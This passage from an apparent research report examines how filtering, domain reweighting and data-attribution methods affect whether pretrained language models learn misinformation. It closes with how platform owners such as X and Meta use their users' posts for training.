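The result also depends on a great deal of computing power. Extrapolating from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text cleaned by simple rules at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

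Large models were also robust to junk added deliberately. Documents with their words in random order hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones, and random strings of letters did little lasting harm. However, Mohri and colleagues note that a model can learn to treat scrambled text as a separate kind of document, whereas a false statement can look just like a true one. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital.

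They argue that such text is fairly rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for documents that shared keywords with MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify each one as supporting or contradicting the correct answer. The table gives the averages.

| Subject | Documents supporting the answer | Documents contradicting it |
|---|---:|---:|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
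| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Even in medical genetics, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by about 12 to 1. About 92% of these documents therefore supported the true version, so a filter could improve the balance only slightly. But people spread few rumours about the material in astronomy or genetics exams, and the balance could be very different for vaccines, elections or breaking news. The researchers accept that models trained on unfiltered text may learn some inaccuracies.

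### Filtering for accuracy

A filter for accuracy would have to check a document's claims. No published filter seems to do this for a whole pretraining corpus. Using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee such a check. Li and colleagues prompted a model to judge whether a text had a good structure, useful facts and no harmful content, but not whether the facts were correct. This method took more compute than fastText and produced worse models.

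*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested a filter for incorrect claims, but at a much smaller scale than pretraining and on models that had already been pretrained. The researchers took documents about particular subjects, written by people or a language model, removed the claims that the filter judged incorrect, and merged the rest into new training text. They found that a model's own internal beliefs can help improve factual accuracy. To filter pretraining data this way, a developer would have to rely on an earlier model, which might have learned the same popular misconceptions.

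Compute is another obstacle. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has 110 million parameters and needed 6,000 GPU hours. If GPU hours rose in proportion to model size, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 3.8 million to read the same text once. Looking up each claim in a reliable source would add to that.

Even a fairly accurate filter could remove more good pages than bad ones. If 1% of a million pages contain a serious falsehood, a filter that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of accurate pages would remove 9,000 false pages and 49,500 accurate ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies whenever false pages are a small minority. Even Alber and colleagues' medical checker, which could rely on a database, wrongly flagged some harmless answers.

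Filtering by subject is more practical. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on a corpus of about 550 billion tokens to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. A list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a later training stage, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, but only 4.96% were removed when a classifier checked the matches, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. The same method could keep the subject of a rumour out of a corpus, but an article that debunks the rumour uses many of the same words, so the filter would probably remove the correction too.

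## Does changing the mix of sources make a model more accurate?

A quality filter keeps or drops individual documents. Developers can also change how often they sample from a whole source, a method called domain reweighting. For example, they could train less on a forum and more on an encyclopedia. Reweighting has raised benchmark scores in many experiments, but developers usually choose the weights to improve average performance, not to reduce false claims.

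### What a weight does to a fact

A developer divides the corpus into domains and gives each domain *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, the share of training tokens that will come from it. The weights sum to one. If the whole run has *T* tokens and the domain contains *N<sub>i</sub>*, the average number of passes over the domain is

$$r_i = \frac{w_i T}{N_i}$$

A statement that appears ten times in a domain therefore appears 10*r<sub>i</sub>* times in training.

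Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens, giving 10% of the mix to a forum of 100 billion tokens and 1% to an encyclopedia of 5 billion. On the forum, 300 posts say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 200 say it doesn't. The encyclopedia has 20 passages that correctly say it doesn't, and no other source mentions the subject. The developer then halves the forum's share, doubles the encyclopedia's, and gives the remaining four percentage points to other text.

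| | Original mix | New mix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passes over the forum | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passes over the encyclopedia | 2 | 4 |
| False statements from the forum | 300 | 150 |
| True statements from the forum | 200 | 100 |
| True statements from the encyclopedia | 40 | 80 |
| True share of all statements | 44% | 55% |

If the model copies these frequencies, its most likely answer changes from false to true. But the forum still supplies three false statements for every two true ones, because changing its weight scales both equally. The share of true statements in any mix lies between the shares in its least and most accurate sources, so reweighting helps only if some source is more accurate about the claim than the others.

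Repetition also limits how far a developer can raise a small source's weight. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as useful as new text, while further passes helped less and less. The encyclopedia in the example has already had four passes.

### How developers choose weights

Some developers set the weight of each source by hand. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when it trained GPT-3 because it considered the text high quality (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, *RegMix*, 2024). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a more systematic approach, used for a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. The developers trained a separate model on each sufficiently large source, then gave more weight to the sources whose models performed well. They also tried an automatic method, which did no better.

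A well-known automatic method dates from 2023, when Xie, Pham and colleagues, in *DoReMi*, used two small models to choose the weights for a large one. They first trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on the default weights. They then trained a second model of the same size with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the second model's parameters, *L<sub>i</sub>(θ)* is its average loss per token on domain *i*, and *L<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup> is the reference model's loss on that domain. The excess loss is *L<sub>i</sub>(θ)* − *L<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup>. The maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the goal of training is to minimize the worst-case excess loss.

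In practice, the weights change gradually. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each domain's weight by *e* raised to the power of its excess loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and smooths them slightly. If there are only two domains, with equal starting weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new weights are about 60% and 40%. Xie and colleagues averaged the weights over the whole run and used the averages to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

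Changing the mix of sources in the Pile raised a model's average accuracy on five tests, mostly of question answering, by 6.5 percentage points. The weight of Common Crawl pages rose from 11% to 61%, while Wikipedia's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. Even so, the model did better on TriviaQA, a test based partly on Wikipedia.

These weights increase for a domain when the reference model predicts its text better than the second model does yet, so they don't rank domains by reliability. A rumour that many people repeat in similar words could meet that condition as well as a fact does. The weights also depended on the size of the small models. When Xie and colleagues used models with one billion parameters, the largest increase went to web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, rather than to Common Crawl.

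RegMix takes a different approach, in four steps:

1. Train many tiny models, each on a different random mix. Liu and colleagues trained 512.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts performance from the weights.
3. Use it to score a very large number of untried mixes and find the best.
4. Train the large model on that mix.

Training the 512 tiny models took about 2% of the computing power needed to train a single model with one billion parameters. The model trained on the mix selected using RegMix performed best among 64 models of one billion parameters each. Liu and colleagues also found that general web text had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark scores than Wikipedia did.

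Many newer methods follow the same plan. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the version the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. They recommend at least three small runs per domain and a cap on how often any domain repeats. They also found that models with one million parameters were too small to rank mixes reliably, while those with 15 million or more ranked them well. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the search by merging trained models to imitate different mixes, instead of training a new model for each.

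All these methods depend on what the developer chooses to measure. RegMix's main experiment minimised loss on Common Crawl text, and Chen and colleagues used 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering. A model trained on a mix that does well on either measure could still repeat a popular misconception.

### Sorting the web by topic and format

Modern corpora consist mostly of Common Crawl pages, so a developer has to divide those pages into domains before reweighting them. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics, such as health, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials. They had Llama 3.1 models label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to label the rest.

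The "comment section" format included Reddit threads and comments under news articles and blog posts. Wettig and colleagues had merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model had trouble distinguishing them. Sites with an explicit question-and-answer structure, such as Stack Exchange and Quora, had a separate format.

The team then used a version of RegMix to choose weights for two benchmarks: MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table shows how the weights of some formats changed, along with the mix left by DCLM's quality classifier.

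| Format | Original share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 4.9% |
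| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

The best weight for forum text depended on the test. The share of comment sections rose slightly when the target was MMLU and fell by more than 40% when it was HellaSwag. When both were targets, it fell by a quarter, while the share of question-and-answer forums more than tripled. Among topics, science and technology rose from 4.1% to 25.5%, and entertainment fell from 8.1% to 3.7%.

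News articles lost about two-thirds of their share in the combined mix, even though they often correct recent rumours. DCLM's classifier also cut news by more than half and increased comment sections by half. That fits Seo and colleagues' suspicion that the classifier had learned to treat news as ordinary web text.

To test the new weights, Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 53.7% with the topic weights, to 53.4% with the format weights, and to 54.6% with both. FineWeb-Edu's quality filter alone reached 54.2%, and adding both sets of weights raised that to 56.2%. On these benchmarks, combining reweighting with filtering worked better than either alone.

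None of the nine benchmarks measures how often a model repeats misinformation. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't capture factual errors, and suggest that scoring individual documents might catch them better. A thread of sound medical advice and a thread of medical myths would both be categorized as comment sections about health, so they would get the same weight.

### Topic or source?

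Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, directly compared weighting training data by topic with weighting it by source. They divided one corpus into its seven original sources and, separately, into 12 topics, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. When they used RegMix to choose the weights, the average score on nine benchmarks rose by 0.40 points with sources and 0.90 with topics. When they used a simpler rule based on the amount of text in each group, it rose by 0.31 points with sources and 1.18 with topics.

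Peng and colleagues attribute the differences to the mix of useful and less useful topics within a single source. C4, for example, includes pages about science and pages about entertainment, and a single weight for C4 raises or lowers them together. The same would apply to a platform with forums on both astronomy and celebrity gossip. But the differences are less than one point, and having 12 groups instead of seven also allows finer adjustment, so the results are only moderate evidence that weighting by topic is better than weighting by source.

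Topic alone is also a poor guide to accuracy, since a medical journal and a forum for miracle cures both discuss health. A developer could combine platform and topic, for instance by reducing the weight of Reddit's health advice but not of its programming answers. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues tested such a combination. *Olmo 3* combines topic weights with a quality score and repeats high-scoring documents more often during training. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, this repetition worked better than just filtering out low-scoring documents.

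### Thresholds for small trusted sources

Raising a trusted source's share of the training text may not improve a model's accuracy until that share passes a certain level. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web pages, then tested the trained models on details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, went from almost zero accuracy at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

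Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When the biographies made up 20% of the mix, the smaller model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mix, so it uses capacity where that lowers the loss most. A general pattern of English helps predict many tokens, while one person's birthplace helps with only a few. Storing the birthplace becomes worthwhile if it appears often enough, or if the model is large enough to have room after learning the more useful patterns.

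Larger models can therefore learn rarer facts. In a further experiment, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to 1/*M*<sup>1.15</sup>, where *M* is the model's size. A model ten times larger could learn facts that appeared about one-fourteenth as often. The team found a similar trend for real facts in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact was.

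Doubling an encyclopedia's weight could therefore make a large difference to some facts and none to those that stay below the threshold. The change would probably be more gradual for the encyclopedia as a whole than for the invented biographies, which had a uniform format and appeared nowhere else. An encyclopedia's facts vary in difficulty, and many also appear on other websites.

A developer can also make each fact more frequent without giving the source more weight. Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often, which raised the larger model's accuracy from near zero to 37%. When they added very short versions of real Wikipedia biographies, giving only a name, birth date and occupation, the model learned up to 20 times as many facts. A brief, frequently repeated correction might work similarly against a rumour, though they didn't test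 this.

Short trial runs can give the wrong weight for a small source. At the same weight, a trial with one-sixteenth of the tokens repeats the source only one-sixteenth as often. Zhou and colleagues mixed about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web pages and looked for the mix that best predicted other Wikipedia articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share of web text in the trial was 85 percentage points lower than in the full run. The best full-length mix was therefore at least 85% web pages, even though the only goal was to predict Wikipedia. When they shrank both datasets to match the shorter run, the difference fell to 10 points.

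### The cost of lowering a platform's weight

Forums hold some knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, such as how to fix an unusual software fault or what living with a rare illness is like. If Gu and colleagues' thresholds apply to this text, lowering a forum's weight could remove its rarest knowledge first. A myth in 10,000 posts would still appear 5,000 times at half the weight, which could be more than enough for a model to learn it. A repair tip that three people posted might fall below the threshold. Rare rumours would disappear too, but the most popular ones would be the hardest to remove.

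DoReMi provides some evidence that reducing a source's weight can do little harm. It cut Stack Exchange's weight from 9.3% to 1.5%, yet the final model predicted Stack Exchange text better than a model trained on the original mix did. The same was true for the other 21 sources in the Pile. But these results are averages over many tokens, so the model could still have lost a few rare facts.

Cutting a platform's weight also removes some of the corrections that its users post. Source labels may avoid this loss, since they help a model separate sources without reducing the amount of text from any of them.

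No published study seems to have changed a social platform's share of the training data and then measured how often the model repeated misinformation. The small experiment in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* comes closest, but it varied the share of all web text, and any effect on TruthfulQA scores was small. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) compared how often three models trained on different data mixtures made up facts. The models also differed in size and in how their developers had cleaned the data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

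To test this directly, researchers could start with rumours and facts they had already found on one platform. They would train several copies of a model on the same total number of tokens, varying the share that comes from that platform. Asking each copy about both sets of claims would show how many true claims a model loses for each false one that reweighting removes.

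## Can a false answer be traced to the platform it came from?

Before lowering a platform's weight in the corpus or removing its posts, a developer might want to know whether a particular falsehood came from that platform. That requires knowing where each document came from and which documents led the model to its answer. Developers can record each document's source while they build the corpus. Finding the documents behind an answer is much harder, because training blends the effects of billions of documents into one set of parameters.

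### What the records keep and lose

Common Crawl stores each page with its web address and the date it was saved. Open corpora often keep the address, so someone who looks up the training documents behind an OLMo answer can usually find the address of the original page.

The address shows where the crawler found the text, not who wrote it first. If a news site quotes a Reddit post, the record contains the news site's address. The date has a similar weakness, because a crawler may save a post months after it was written, and after saving articles that repeat it.

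Deduplication also removes information about where text came from. If the same text appears on a forum and on 20 other sites, the recorded source depends on which copy the software happens to keep. Many web pages also lack a stable name. For the citation experiments in *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make up titles for Common Crawl pages and merged near-duplicates so that each document had one identifier.

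Training text that a language model has rewritten may not be traceable to a platform at all. A quiz question that a model wrote from a Reddit post can be traced to Reddit only if the developer copies the post's address into the question's record. When a model writes text without a source document, any false claim in it may come from that model's own training data, which the developer may never have had.

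### Audits of public datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has tried to reconstruct these histories for public datasets. It began with 1,858 text datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video datasets, released between 1990 and 2024. They traced each dataset to its original sources by hand, sometimes through a chain of websites, code repositories and papers.

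YouTube supplied 71% of the hours of video and 69% of the hours of speech, nearly a million hours of each. The next most common sources supplied fewer than 100,000. Speech datasets mostly used phone calls, recordings by paid or volunteer speakers, and audiobooks before internet videos overtook them starting in 2018.

These percentages don't describe the text that chatbots learn from. The speech datasets are mainly for training transcription software, and the audit's text datasets are for post-training, not pretraining. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over a trillion tokens of the text in those post-training datasets. Text written by AI models grew fastest, from less than 0.1% of the encyclopedia total in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

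The audit also measured how much documentation disappears when people repackage datasets. Only 21% of the text, by tokens, carried a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% came at least partly from a source with such a restriction. The team found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of text datasets and 36% of video datasets. The name of the forum a text came from can be lost in the same way as a licence restriction.

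### Searching the corpus for exact matches

Even perfect records would only show what the corpus contains. The simplest way to connect the corpus to an answer is to search it for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

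The tool works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those with the least common combinations of words, up to one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

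The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found web pages with those words.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the page caused the answer or that the answer is true. The model might have produced the same sentence without that page. Matching can also miss the true source, because a model can learn a claim from documents that word it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness when it tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments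 that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. People also change a rumour's wording when they retell it, so matching may miss its source too.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates don't depend on matching words. They approximate what would happen to an answer if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Retraining once per document is impossible at this scale, so researchers calculate the effect from the finished model:

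$$I(d, a) \approx g_a^{\top} H^{-1} g_d$$

Here *g<sub>d</sub>* is the gradient for document *d*, which describes how training on that document would change the weights, and *g<sub>a</sub>* is the gradient for the answer *a*. *H* corrects for how sharply the model's penalty rises when different weights change. A high score means training on the document would change the weights in similar ways to training on the answer.

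*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied its own version, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages in the model's training corpus. In a test on 5,415 facts, a keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

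But the passages TrackStar chose had more effect on the model. Training the finished model for one more step on a passage raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's choices and 0.83 for the keyword search's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than even sentences known to state the fact.

An influential document therefore often doesn't state the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The name may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city. Other passages just repeated the answer many times, which could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question.

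For 28.5% of 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer, but many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed comedian. Most of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer. This suggests that the model was often guessing, and a guessed answer may not come from any false post.

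### How reliable are the estimates?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three influence methods against retraining. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, then examined the facts that only the full model had learned. At best, 35% of the ten sentences a method ranked most influential mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, one method returned sentences with only one of the names 66% of the time and with both 19% of the time.

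Removing the supporting sentences caused a net drop in accuracy of only 3.2 points on Wikipedia and 3.7 on another corpus. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because the removal also weakened competing wrong answers. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame" for people whose data did not cause the behaviour.

Tracing is also harder when many documents repeat the same claim, as happens with a rumour. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. A stronger method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK's success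 rate also fell to almost zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents that resembled the question.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is usually concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole text hides it. They raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points by counting only the highest-scoring tokens and changing how the gradient treats words the model already predicts confidently. The method is promising, but they developed it on artificial facts with one correct set of sources. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers change the data.

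### Training a model to cite its sources

A developer could instead train the model to name its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 documents about invented people. They added an identifier to each document and continued pretraining. They then used half the documents to train the model to give an identifier with each answer, and tested it on the other half.

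When the model answered correctly, it ranked the right document first 47.3% of the time. Reaching that rate required repeating the document's identifier after every sentence, which added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

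Every fact in this experiment appeared in exactly one document, so each question had a single right answer. Tracing facts to their sources is harder with real text. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and newly written documents. When they only added a title to the end of each document, 2.4% of the model's citations on questions about scientific papers were correct. They then generated practice questions that taught the model to go from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title. This raised the figure to 32.6%, but used seven times as many tokens as the original documents.

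A correct citation in these tests names a document that supports the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the answer there, since Qwen was already pretrained and may have known many of the facts. Both teams also restricted the model to identifiers that exist, so it could cite a real document even when its answer was a guess. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by adding identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. A developer who did that couldn't use this method to trace a false answer to a forum, because the forum's posts would have no identifiers.

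### Changing the documents and retraining

The most direct way to test a cause is to change the documents and train again. Nadkarni and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from a copy saved early in pretraining, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that part of the training.

For simple facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both names. The model then learned fewer facts, but its accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced documents that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17 to 44% of all the documents in the stretch.

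They also used a keyword search to find 1,000 relevant documents for each question in a set of exam questions. In one experiment, they removed the documents for questions the model had just learned to answer. In another, they added documents for questions it would normally learn slightly later. The table shows accuracy with the original documents and with the changed ones.

| Model and question set | Original → documents removed | Original → documents added |
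|---|---:|---:|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% → 76.0% | 21.3% → 29.1% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% → 70.2% | 15.2% → 22.7% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% → 48.3% | 20.4% → 47.1% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% → 46.8% | 13.6% → 53.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% → 65.3% | 14.9% → 34.5% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% → 50.6% | 11.9% → 59.4% |

Always choosing the most common option would score 25 to 28%, so removing the documents never erased all the learning. Adding documents helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, whose accuracy on MMLU and OpenBookQA stayed close to or below that baseline. When the team chose documents by meaning instead of keywords, the smaller model's OpenBookQA score was slightly lower after adding them, at 13.6%, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

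Some of the remaining knowledge probably came from earlier stretches of training that the team didn't change. The searches were also imperfect. In a sample of the matched documents graded with GPT-5, between 10% and 61% were rated as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and search method. The experiments cover only early pretraining, so they can't show how easily a developer could remove a fact from a finished model.

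Nadkarni and colleagues chose documents by content, but a developer could use the same procedure to test a platform's influence by replacing only that platform's posts about a rumour.

### Following one rumour

Suppose the invented town of Port Calder closes its reservoir for repairs. A Reddit user writes that "they shut the res bc of some chemical spill". Forty news sites report a chemical leak, and an online encyclopedia then cites one of them. Eight other articles give the true reason. A model trained on all 50 documents later states that Port Calder "closed its reservoir after a chemical leak". Based on the experiments above, the methods might return the following results.

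| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Exact text search | The encyclopedia and news articles that share the answer's wording |
| Influence estimate | A mixture of news reports, other pages about Port Calder and pages about other leaks |
| Source-citing model | One document, perhaps the encyclopedia article |
| Retraining without the Reddit post | Almost no change in the answer |
| Retraining without the news articles | Far fewer false answers |

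The exact search misses the post because the post is worded differently. The source-citing model might favour the encyclopedia because an article titled "Port Calder" is easy to guess from the question. Huang and colleagues saw this with Wikipedia, where models could often cite article titles without special training.

The retraining results follow from the counts. If the model copies the frequencies in its training data, it gives the false version a probability of 42/50, or 84%. Retraining without the Reddit post lowers this to 41/49, or 83.7%, while retraining without the 40 news articles lowers it to 2/10, or 20%. An accurate influence estimate would also show a tiny effect for the post, because it approximates the effect of removing it.

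But if nobody had written the post, none of the other 41 false documents would exist. Retraining and influence estimates don't capture this, because they measure a document's effect on the model and not on the people who copied it. The post might not be in the corpus, since Dolma's filters would have removed a post of this length. In that case, the model would have learned a Reddit rumour without training on any Reddit text.

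The false answer can therefore reasonably be traced to two sources. The rumour began on Reddit, but the model learned it mostly from news sites, so lowering Reddit's weight in training would barely affect the answer. Finding where the rumour began requires comparing publication times and following links between pages, as a journalist would.

### Who can use these methods

Anyone can run OLMoTrace on the OLMo models it supports. Researchers can also repeat the retraining experiments, because the Allen Institute publishes the training data, its order and saved copies of the model. Influence estimates need the weights, the corpus and a lot of storage. Chang and colleagues' index took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, and OLMo 2's training data has nearly 29 times as many tokens.

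Developers of models such as Llama release the weights but not the corpus, so outsiders can't search the training text or calculate the influence of documents they don't have. They can still test whether the model completes a known article, as DFRLab did with Russian propaganda. With a closed chatbot, almost nobody outside the company can do more than that. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but outsiders would need the documents themselves to trace an answer.

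A developer could run all these tests privately and publish only a convenient result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data's influence. Outsiders without the corpus could not check whether another method had pointed to a different source.

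## What changes when the developer owns the platform?

A developer that owns a social platform can affect a model's factual beliefs before any posts reach the corpus. It decides who may post, which posts spread, which are removed, who else can copy them, how much they count in training, and whether its chatbot posts back to the platform. It also holds records that could help it tell reliable posts from false ones. Most of the public evidence about how owners use these powers concerns X and Grok.

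### The owners and what they disclose

xAI, which develops Grok, acquired X in March 2025, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. These dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, and the filing warns investors that he will still be able to decide any matter requiring shareholder approval. In July 2026 the AI company changed its name to SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

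SpaceX calls X a "distribution and data engine" for its AI products. It mostly emphasizes Grok's real-time access to posts, which is retrieval rather than training. Social Media Today quotes a similar passage about "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows" from a platform with about 350 million posts a day. If the average post were 30 tokens long, X would produce as much text in nine days as all the Reddit posts in Dolma, though Dolma's length filters would remove most posts that short. None of this shows how much of Grok's training corpus comes from X.

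Meta left its own users' data out of Llama 2. By September 2024, however, it had acknowledged training on every public Facebook and Instagram post since 2007 by users outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024). It was also training on people's conversations with its chatbots. In April 2025 Meta listed public posts from both platforms among the training data for Llama 4, but didn't say what share of the data they made up. The next month it began using the public posts of adults in the EU.

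Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trains some of its models, including Gemini, on a selection of YouTube videos, but the confirmation did not cover the comments on them. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, trains AI writing tools on members' profiles and public posts unless they opt out, and extended this to the EU in November 2025. In its announcement, LinkedIn did not say whether the same posts help train Copilot, Microsoft's general chatbot.

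In China, Tencent owns both WeChat and the chatbot Yuanbao, which can search articles from WeChat's public accounts. This is retrieval rather than training, and Tencent hasn't published how much WeChat text it used to train its own models.

### What X's terms allow

X first said that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", but later began using public posts for training and fine-tuning, according to the technology site Thurrott. X gave several reasons for the change, including keeping Grok "politically unbiased".

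Since 15 November 2024, X's terms have given it a licence to train AI models on users' posts, as Maruf reported in *X changed its terms of service to let its AI train*. X may also pass posts to other companies, and it doesn't pay users for either use, according to a copy of the terms kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. X's privacy policy separately allows it to train models on the information it collects about users and on publicly available information, according to another ConductAtlas record.

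The 2026 terms expressly treat prompts and AI outputs as user content, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The training licence therefore covers text that Grok wrote as well as text that people wrote.

In X's settings, users can turn off training on their posts. DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, points out that this stops future use but doesn't affect data X has already collected. These permissions show what X may do with posts, but not which posts it selected for Grok or how often it repeated them in training.

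### Posting, ranking and removal

An owner first decides who may post. If the owner bans a group that spreads a health myth, the group's later posts can't enter the corpus. Dolma's developers carried Reddit's bans over into training data by leaving out subreddits that Reddit had banned. But a ban can also silence people who correct a myth, so stricter moderation doesn't guarantee a more accurate corpus.

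Ranking changes how many people read a claim and repeat it. Suppose a false post would normally lead 20 people to retell it in their own words, but the platform recommends it widely and 200 people do so. A corpus that samples all public posts evenly will then contain about ten times as many versions of the claim, even though nobody changed the training mix. Deduplication won't remove these reworded versions.

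The effect could be larger if the developer also chooses posts by popularity. According to DeleteMe, the public data that X may share for training includes engagement. In the "brain rot" experiment, short, popular posts damaged a model's reasoning more than long posts with no interactions did.

Removing false posts from the platform keeps them out of a training set only if the owner removes them before copying the data. If doctors and journalists opt out of having their posts used for training more often than people who spread rumours, the remaining posts will be less accurate on average, though there seem to be no published figures on who opts out.

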